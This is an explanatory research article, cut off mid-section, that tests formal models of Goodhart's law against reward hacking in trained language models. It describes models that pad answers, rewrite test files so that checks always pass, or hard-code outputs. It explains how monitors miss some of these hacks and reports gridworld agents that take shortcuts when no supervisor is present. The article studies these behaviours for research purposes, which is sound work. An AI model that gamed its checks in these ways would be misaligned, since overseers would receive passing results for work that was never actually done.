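# Testing formal models of Goodhart's law against reward hacking in trained language models

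## Proxy reward, true reward and how both are measured

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. Charles Goodhart stated a version of it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The common wording is later and broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

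Training a language model by reinforcement learning needs a number to push up. That number, the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, which is how well the output does what the designers wanted, whether or not the proxy registers it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between the two, for a prompt x and a response y, as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

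with r* for the true reward and r̃ for the proxy. A model hacks the reward when it gains r̃ in a way that does nothing for r*, or lowers it. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, a stage that researchers call overoptimization.

Theorists have proposed several formal models of how the gap between proxy and true reward changes under optimization pressure, and the models' predictions differ. Testing them against real training runs requires measuring the proxy reward, the true reward, and how far training has moved the language model. The training code already computes the proxy reward at every step, but the other two take extra work to measure.

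### Two ways of training, and a hack from each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single score. Finally, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

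The usual way to fit the reward model is to let the difference between two scores set the predicted probability that people prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Only the difference enters. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which is a nuisance when one wants to compare two reward models.

The standard example of hacking under RLHF is the padded answer. If a user asks what year a treaty took effect, a good response is just the year. Many reward models give a higher score to a response that restates the question, gives the year, adds two paragraphs of background and ends with a confident summary, even though it is no more useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that human raters disproportionately favour longer outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. *Reward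 Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. The training reward alone does not reveal the problem. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in which the reward keeps rising while performance on downstream evaluations peaks and then declines.

Some reward models favour concise answers over verbose ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems. DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was the concise one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI showed the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. Anyone testing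 a prediction that training will inflate length therefore has to measure the bias of the particular reward model first.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in 2024 in their work on the Tülu 3 models, and DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. The language model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs a test suite on the code, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The learning algorithm then makes the passing attempts more likely. Models can still hack this reward because a verifier checks only what somebody thought to check, although Wang and colleagues remark that people often assume RLVR is robust against hacking because it involves no human judgment. *TritonRL* (2025)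 describes models that were asked to write custom kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips, but called ready-made PyTorch modules instead. The outputs were correct and passed the unit tests, even though the models had not written the kernels.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where this kind of failure can occur. The model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It is supposed to write the expression in solution.py, which a function in test.py then checks, but it can edit both files. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, an honest solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can hack the task by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the check so that it always returns True. Either hack passes the tests and gets a proxy reward of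 1. Khalifa and colleagues compute the true reward by evaluating the expression against the original numbers and target, and they do not use it in training. They count an attempt as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

Such data give two fractions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 40, and 10 of those 40 are hacks. The hack rate is 10% of all attempts, while the hacked share is 25% of the accepted responses, which are the ones rewarded. The onset of hacking is the training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold.

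### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Padding and test tampering both fit Goodhart's law, but they work through different mechanisms, and a formal model usually describes only one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The basketball examples that follow are Garrabrant's, from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the article.

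Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, then picking the cases with the highest metric also picks cases with lucky errors, and the goal falls short of what the metric promised. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who stands 6'3". When goal and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the shortfall has an exact size. Gao and colleagues give the expected gain in the goal per unit of metric as

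Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

so if the error varies as much as the goal does, half of every gain in the metric is luck.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which its relation to the goal was observed. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Length is again the natural example for reward models. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may extend that rule to lengths where it no longer holds.

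Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a metric that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a person who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players are tall. Similarly, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but training that increases only length does not make answers more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal that exploits someone else's reliance on the metric. For example, aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height to teams that use height to select players.

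Test tampering is hard to classify in this scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which changes the metric without teaching the students anything. They class this as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the optimiser, and as a different case if the teacher is an agent under someone else's rules. A language model that rewrites test.py is similarly ambiguous, because one can regard it as part of the optimiser or as an agent responding to an incentive. The nearest fit seems to be their "cobra effect", an adversarial kind of Goodhart in which an incentive leads an agent to manipulate the metric. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, but they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

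*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind hardly resembles Goodhart's original law. Both objections have some merit, but the categories are distinct enough for testing because they lead to different predictions. Well-behaved noise slows the growth of true reward without reversing it, while extremal effects can cause true reward to decline.

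### Finding out the true reward

People are the obvious judges of true reward, but they are expensive, and fitting a curve takes many measurements of small effects. Gao and colleagues instead used what they call a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project whose score they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, holding back a tenth for validation. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting language model averaged zero, and they scaled the gold scores to unit variance. When they optimised a language model's responses against a proxy, the gold score first rose and later fell.

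This method lets an experimenter vary the size of the proxy model, or the amount of data behind it, while holding everything else fixed, and measuring the "true" reward takes only one more pass through a network. Its weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. If both models overrate padding, a padded answer scores well on both and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend, and that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. All of their reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, which makes shared errors more likely, so a gold curve most likely understates the damage from overoptimization.

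A related method that takes fewer resources splits the human preference data in half and fits a reward model to each half. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022, training a policy against one reward model and scoring it with the other. Lambert reports that gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second at around 150,000 training samples. Both halves of the data still reflect any biases the raters had.

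In coding, hidden tests, which the grader runs but the language model does not see, serve as the gold model. When Khalifa and colleagues applied their trained models to ordinary programming problems, they showed at most three test cases per problem and hid the rest. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, adds further safeguards. Its verifiers for optimisation tasks generate inputs at grading time so that a function cannot return outputs it stored earlier. A step also earns zero if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

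Passing tests that the model never saw is much better evidence than passing tests it could read, but any test suite checks only a finite number of cases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared the behaviour of patches with that of the reference fix for each software bug. Of 873 executed trajectories from the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, 19.4% passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. Having a language model write more tests does not reliably solve this, because 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote failed on the reference fix itself.

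A count of hidden-test failures also mixes ordinary bugs with hacks, because code that overlooks an edge case and code that returns memorised outputs can pass the same visible tests and fail the same hidden one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates false positives, where wrong code passes, from false negatives, where correct code fails, and treats hacking as a special case of the false positive. To identify definite cheating, Khalifa and colleagues gave the solution and both sets of tests to a model judge, gpt-5-nano, which flagged code that copied values from the visible tests or returned hard-coded results.

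A judge of this kind can look at how a model passed the tests, which a pass count cannot show. But the judge is also a language model with blind spots, and if developers used its verdict as a training reward, the verdict would become another proxy. Detection also depends on which hacks the judge or monitor looks for. In *Countdown-Code*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters hacked almost exclusively by overriding the check in test.py, whereas a smaller Qwen model changed the problem in solution.py and left test.py alone. A monitor that watched only test.py would have missed the smaller model's hacks, which made up about 60% of its attempts.

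Human audit can check the automatic labels. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers inspected 400 submissions that an automatic criterion had flagged and confirmed every one as a hack. If those 400 were a random sample of the flagged submissions, very likely fewer than 1% of all flagged submissions are false alarms. However, an audit of flagged cases cannot reveal the hacks that the criterion missed, which matter a good deal when hacking is rare. Human judges also make mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, and human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

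Researchers can measure the true reward exactly only on tasks they can check completely, such as the arithmetic in *Countdown-Code*, and these tasks are small. The true reward is less certain on realistic tasks, so it makes sense to trust a theory only if it holds in both settings.

### Measuring how far training has gone

A theory of Goodhart's law describes what happens as optimisation increases, so a test needs a horizontal axis. Counting training steps will not do, because a step means something different at every learning rate. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the trained model π and the starting model π₀:

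KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples responses from the trained model, calculates how many times likelier each is under that model than under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats, and zero means that the two models behave identically. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a useful special case. If the new model keeps only the responses that fall in some class, and the starting model produced that class with probability p, the divergence is −log p. A model that always does what the starting model did one time in a hundred therefore has a divergence of about 4.6 nats. KL divergence is not a true distance, though it is often called one, because swapping the two models can change its value.

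Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to apply a known amount of optimisation. One draws n responses from the starting model, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest. No training takes place, and the standard value for the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n draws. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under this density the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

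For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, and for n = 256 it gives 5.545 − 0.996 = 4.549 nats. Sampling 16 times as many responses adds 2.7 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. A single pool of N responses yields an estimate for every smaller n. If the responses are ranked by proxy score, with rank 1 the worst, the response at rank i wins in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets of size n. Weighting each response's true reward by the fraction of subsets it wins, then summing, gives the best-of-n estimate.

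*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the standard formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so rare that n draws almost never repeat one, which is plausible for long free text. But with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. This matters for RLVR because a verifier gives only two scores. Suppose the starting model passes 20% of the time and ties among passing responses are broken at random. The divergence then levels off at −log 0.2, about 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 4.55 at n = 256. Plotting results against the formula would make the axis nearly three times too long, and most of it would cover a range where increasing n barely changes the model's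 output.

KL is a good axis for comparing runs of a single optimisation method, but not for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. A model that learned to open every answer with a phrase the starting model used one time in a thousand would have a KL of 6.9 nats with no change in reward. A model that learned to overwrite the test file on every attempt, where the starting model did so in one attempt out of ten, would have a KL of only 2.3 nats.

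When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold and peaked at a higher gold score. A result from one method should not be assumed to hold for the other until it has been tested there.

### When a comparison counts as a test

A curve that fits existing data is weak evidence for a theory, because a researcher who tries enough formulas will find one that fits. Gao and colleagues say they chose theirs by experimenting with the data. They got stronger evidence by settling on a formula for best-of-n with data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then running the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They report that the formula predicted the new results well. Researchers testing a theory have to fix its prediction before running the experiment,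 or at least before anyone looks at the data.

A formal model must also rule out some outcome that an experiment could observe. The regressional model with normally distributed noise implies that true reward keeps rising with proxy reward, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues true reward eventually fell. This model is therefore wrong as a complete account of those runs. Gao and colleagues mention two possible changes, which are to assume a different noise distribution or to add another kind of Goodhart effect. Either is reasonable, provided the revised model also rules out some observable outcome.

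Finally, a test needs a rival model that makes a different prediction. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy leaves out features that people care about. Gao and colleagues say the curves this model produces in toy environments are very similar to their own. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, may also make true reward fall after an initial rise. A rise and fall in true reward is therefore evidence against simple noise but does little to distinguish heavy-tailed noise from neglected features. These two explanations predict different patterns in individual responses. Heavy-tailed error should produce a few responses with extremely high proxy scores, while a neglected feature should decline across nearly all responses.

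## Theorems that say hacking is possible, and what could count against them

Several of the best-known results on reward hacking prove that an optimiser could increase proxy reward while reducing true reward. A training run cannot disprove a theorem, so the useful questions are whether the theorem's assumptions hold for language models and, if they do, which outcomes it rules out.

The theorems come from reinforcement learning theory, which describes behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model with fixed weights can be treated as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Every policy therefore has one return under the proxy reward and another under the true reward.

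### Hackable proxies and actual hacking

The first formal definition of reward hacking came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Given a true reward and a set of policies, they call a proxy hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the return. Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

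Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only pick a fixed set of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, six days in ten, earns an average of 0.6 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two measures rank these options in opposite orders.

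Randomness has the same effect in general. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and take the best and worst policies, on which it must agree with the true reward. Tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between them can give any return in between. Any third policy therefore matches one weighting on the proxy and one on the true reward. If these weightings differ, a weighting between them beats the third policy on one measure and loses on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. So the weightings must be equal, and the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for policies that cannot toss a coin at the start and remember it. Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it reproduces the true ranking or gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy does not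 avoid this result.

For a finite set of policies the result reverses, and an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists. It is therefore loose to say that unhackable proxies are very rare. Language models do not fit neatly into either case. They give every token some positive probability, as the policies in the first result may, but a network has far too few parameters to represent every such policy, and Skalse and colleagues left their analysis of restricted infinite sets incomplete. In practice it hardly matters, because one can usually write down an offending pair. Consider three policies for a coding task in which the model can edit the tests:

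| Policy | Passes the tests (proxy) | Solves the task (true) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the starting model | 40% | 40% |
| B, a better programmer | 90% | 90% |
| C, a test tamperer | 60% | 0% |

Going from A to C raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable. But B has the highest proxy return, and a training run that goes directly from A to B involves no hacking. Another run might reach C and stay there, or pass through C on the way to B. The proxy is hackable in all these cases because the definition compares pairs of policies, regardless of the path training takes. The theorem would therefore still be true if hacking occurred in none of a thousand runs, or in all of them.

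To predict how often hacking occurs, we need to know how likely training is to reach C. Suppose the starting model tampers with the tests once in a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 attempts. There is about a 10% chance that the model tampers at least once and gives the algorithm something to reinforce. The definition includes neither the tampering rate nor the number of attempts. Models of how a hack grows during training, or of which qualities a proxy fails to measure, add assumptions of this kind.

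Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that their definition includes harmless cases. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but it will not find that policy by chance. They suggest weighting each pair of policies by the chance that an optimiser encounters it, and ignoring pairs whose true returns barely differ. The closest their article comes to giving a frequency is a count from Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. Because Pan and colleagues chose those proxies themselves, the count is weak evidence about proxies in general.

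### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the path of optimisation as well as the policies, so they can say something about when the true reward should fall. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and the return measures how far the point lies in that direction. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are policies that never randomise.

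One can then measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after projecting both onto the space that the polytope occupies. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90° and training starts in the interior, moving in the proxy's direction raises both returns at first. The true return can start to fall once the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn.

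A simple case is a flat slice of the polytope with a horizontal ceiling, where the proxy points 20° to the right of straight up and the true reward points 20° to the left, so they are 40° apart. An optimiser that takes the steepest route moves in the proxy's direction, so each unit of distance raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by cos 40°, or 0.77. At the ceiling, the optimiser can keep raising the proxy return only by moving right along it. Each unit of distance then raises the proxy return by sin 20°, or 0.34, and lowers the true return by the same amount. If the true reward had pointed 10° to the right of straight up, 10° from the proxy, the true return would have kept rising along the ceiling.

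In general, the true return can fall after a turn only if the angle between the proxy and true rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 40° and 20°. Karwowski and colleagues show that the second angle shrinks as steepest ascent continues, so each further turn carries more risk. They use this to explain why more optimisation makes a fall more likely.

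The geometry also yields a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that one believes possible between the proxy and the true reward, and scale the proxy to length 1. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ

With θ at 40°, the threshold is 0.64. The rate is 1 along the first stretch of the example, which is above the threshold, and 0.34 along the ceiling, which is below it, so training stops at the turn. With θ at 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and training continues. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle would fall. If the true reward had pointed 40° to the other side of the proxy, it would have risen by 0.87 per unit along the ceiling, and stopping at the turn would have lost that gain.

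Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on small decision problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Their stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type of problem.

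The 19.3% is an actual frequency, which the definition of a hackable proxy cannot provide. But it applies to randomly drawn rewards mixed in fixed proportions, and nobody chooses reward models or test suites that way. The theory implies that proxies closer to the true reward would have produced fewer falls. The dependence on the angle is the result that might carry over to language models.

The account can be applied to a language model by taking a single prompt and treating each possible response as one action. The projection then subtracts each reward's average over all responses, and the cosine of the angle becomes the ordinary correlation between proxy and true reward, with every possible response counting equally. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so the angle would mostly reflect how a reward model scores text that no trained model writes. A pre-trained model also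 gives almost every string a probability very close to zero, so it starts close to many faces, and the stretch on which both returns must rise could be very short.

The theory rules out true reward peaking in the middle of a straight stretch, because each return changes at a constant rate between turns. Such a peak would count against the theory, or at least against the assumption that the training algorithm roughly follows the steepest route. If true reward fell before the rule called for a stop, that would show only that θ was too small. Checking for turns would require estimating the frequencies from sampled behaviour, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may be resource-intensive and noisy. With so many faces, a language model's path might also bend almost continuously, making the prediction hard to distinguish from a smooth curve.

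### Correlation where the starting model actually goes

Weighting behaviour by how often an existing policy produces it avoids the problem with gibberish. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking using a base policy, which for RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. They want a definition to exclude rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that would lower the true reward, but it would not be hacking. They also want the definition to set a threshold below which performance is bad enough to count as hacking.

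The base policy supplies both. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. A compact version of the condition appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025):

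J_true(π*) < J_true(π_ref)

where π* is the policy that maximises the proxy and π_ref is the base policy.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The definition allows the two to diverge without limit in situations that normal driving never reaches.

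In the three-policy example, B maximises the proxy and solves 90% of the tasks, compared with 40% for the starting model. The proxy is therefore not hackable by this definition, though it is by Skalse and colleagues' definition. A definition is more useful for testing if some imperfect proxies don't count as hackable. But the threshold here is low. If true reward starts at 0, climbs to 1.0 and falls back to 0.4, the run shows overoptimization even though true reward never drops below the threshold.

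Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that a higher correlation allows a smaller penalty. The distance in their theory is the χ² divergence. For a trained policy π and base policy π₀ it is

χ² = average over π₀ of (π/π₀ − 1)²

One can derive a bound of this kind in a few lines. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most that amount times √χ². The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward, so

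true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

For best-of-n sampling with continuous scores, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If r = 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed, then at n = 16, χ² is 7.26 and the expected proxy gain is 1.77 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. By n = 32 the bound is negative and no longer guarantees any gain. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the actual gain would be 0.8 times the proxy gain, or 1.41 at n = 16, and it would keep growing with n. The bound describes the worst error compatible with the correlation, and real errors may be much milder. A run that continues past the point where the bound turns negative and still improves the true reward is therefore consistent with the theory.

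The choice of χ² over KL makes a more testable difference. If a trained model always does something that the starting model did one time in 100, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and χ² is 99. If the starting model did it only one time in 10,000, the KL divergence doubles to 9.2 nats, while χ² rises to 9,999. A χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on behaviour that was very rare before training. Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often policies visit each state and action, instead of comparing their action probabilities alone. The two comparisons are the same for a single response to a given prompt, if the whole response counts as one action, but they can differ for an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

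Laidlaw and colleagues examined traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty broke the correlation and pushed true reward below the base policy's level. They report that χ² regularisation reduced hacking more than the usual KL penalty in all four settings. These results support the definition as a description of hacking and the χ² penalty as a remedy. They are not evidence of how often hacking occurs, because the study used benchmark environments already known for it.

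The comparison of penalties is the part that new data could contradict. An experimenter could estimate r by scoring the starting model's responses with both the proxy and a gold reward model, then train one language model with each penalty and compare gold scores at equal proxy reward. If the KL penalty did as well as the χ² penalty across many reward models, the practical case for χ² would weaken, though the bound would still hold.

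### Catastrophe under full optimisation

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest claim about what hacking can do. It considers a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the highest true reward that can be expected from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the highest true reward that can be expected from a capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no information about the designer's wishes. Such an agent may rearrange the world to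 pursue an arbitrary goal, so in the cases they have in mind this baseline is close to zero and far below the first. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V set between the two baselines.

Marklund and colleagues then prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here v is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent obtains. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. It matters because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes are attainable. The proxy has to work like a list of safe outcomes, and if each is attainable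 with probability p, the agent goes through about 1/p of them before finding one it can reach.

With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A single preference between two responses carries at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used would provide at most 100,000 bits, which is too few by a factor of at least 23. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

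The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. Under that assumption, no reward model could generalise to a response it had not seen, so the assumption is plainly too strong for RLHF. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The second version's force seems to depend on this argument. If a group is broad enough that a capable agent can nearly always reach some member of it, p is close to 1 and the required information shrinks to a few bits.

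The other major assumption is full optimisation of a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can beat the harmless baseline if a penalty limits how hard the agent optimises. Together the results suggest that true performance rises and then falls as optimisation increases, but they do not indicate where it peaks. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with its weights frozen, and Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of such systems to future work. Mild hacks in small coding tasks therefore neither confirm the theorem nor count against it. Evidence that p is large for realistic groups of outcomes would challenge it more directly.

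### Language-model agents in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on these questions with language models. Çağatan and Zhao made text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017. Some of these environments have an observed reward, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models".

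The first tests used four models without any training on the task. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow and averaged a hidden reward of 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42. The prompt described neither the objective nor the reward, so GPT-5-mini's behavior is weak evidence that it was pursuing the reward and exploiting it. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96, so at least part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

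The training runs are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models of every size settled into the back-and-forth loop. In Absent Supervisor, where the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, the models learned to take the shortcut. This still happened when training gave credit for individual steps, the prompt encouraged exploration, the model saw more of its own history, or a bonus was added for randomness. Hacking clearly occurs in these environments and is hard to remove.

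The claim that hacking is structural has much weaker support. Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve hidden performance, but hidden reward rose in their own baselines. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward rose from −62.5 before training to about +25 afterwards, while its observed reward rose from −62.5 to about +40. In Boat Race, hidden reward rose from between −23 and −29 to around 0 for the two largest models. A gap opened between the two rewards, but both increased. These runs are not reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, if the untrained model is the base policy.

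A further difficulty is that the proxy in Boat Race did not favour the hack. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about 24 by completing laps, while the trained models earned about 22 from the loop. The trained models found a decent strategy early and never sampled the better one, which is also how Çağatan and Zhao explain the result. This is a failure to explore, whereas the theorems concern excessive optimisation.

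Island Navigation works almost as a control, because its observed and hidden rewards are identical. The models with up to 7 billion parameters still settled on the bad strategy of walking into the water, which ended the episode quickly and avoided further step penalties. Since models can get stuck on a bad strategy without a flawed proxy, the same behaviour in Boat Race is poor evidence that flawed proxies cause it.

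The results also don't show how often hacking would occur in other environments. Çağatan and Zhao trained on only two environments with separate hidden rewards, both designed to contain a fault, and chose them for their clear failure modes. They also used few random seeds, and the largest model's runs in both environments ended before training had converged. A simple follow-up would start Boat Race training from a model that already completes laps. If hacking is structural, the model should drift towards the loop as training continues. If the cause is poor exploration, it should keep completing laps, which earn at least as much proxy reward.

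## Testing models that treat the reward's error as noise

The simplest quantitative account of Goodhart's law treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus a random error:

U = V + X

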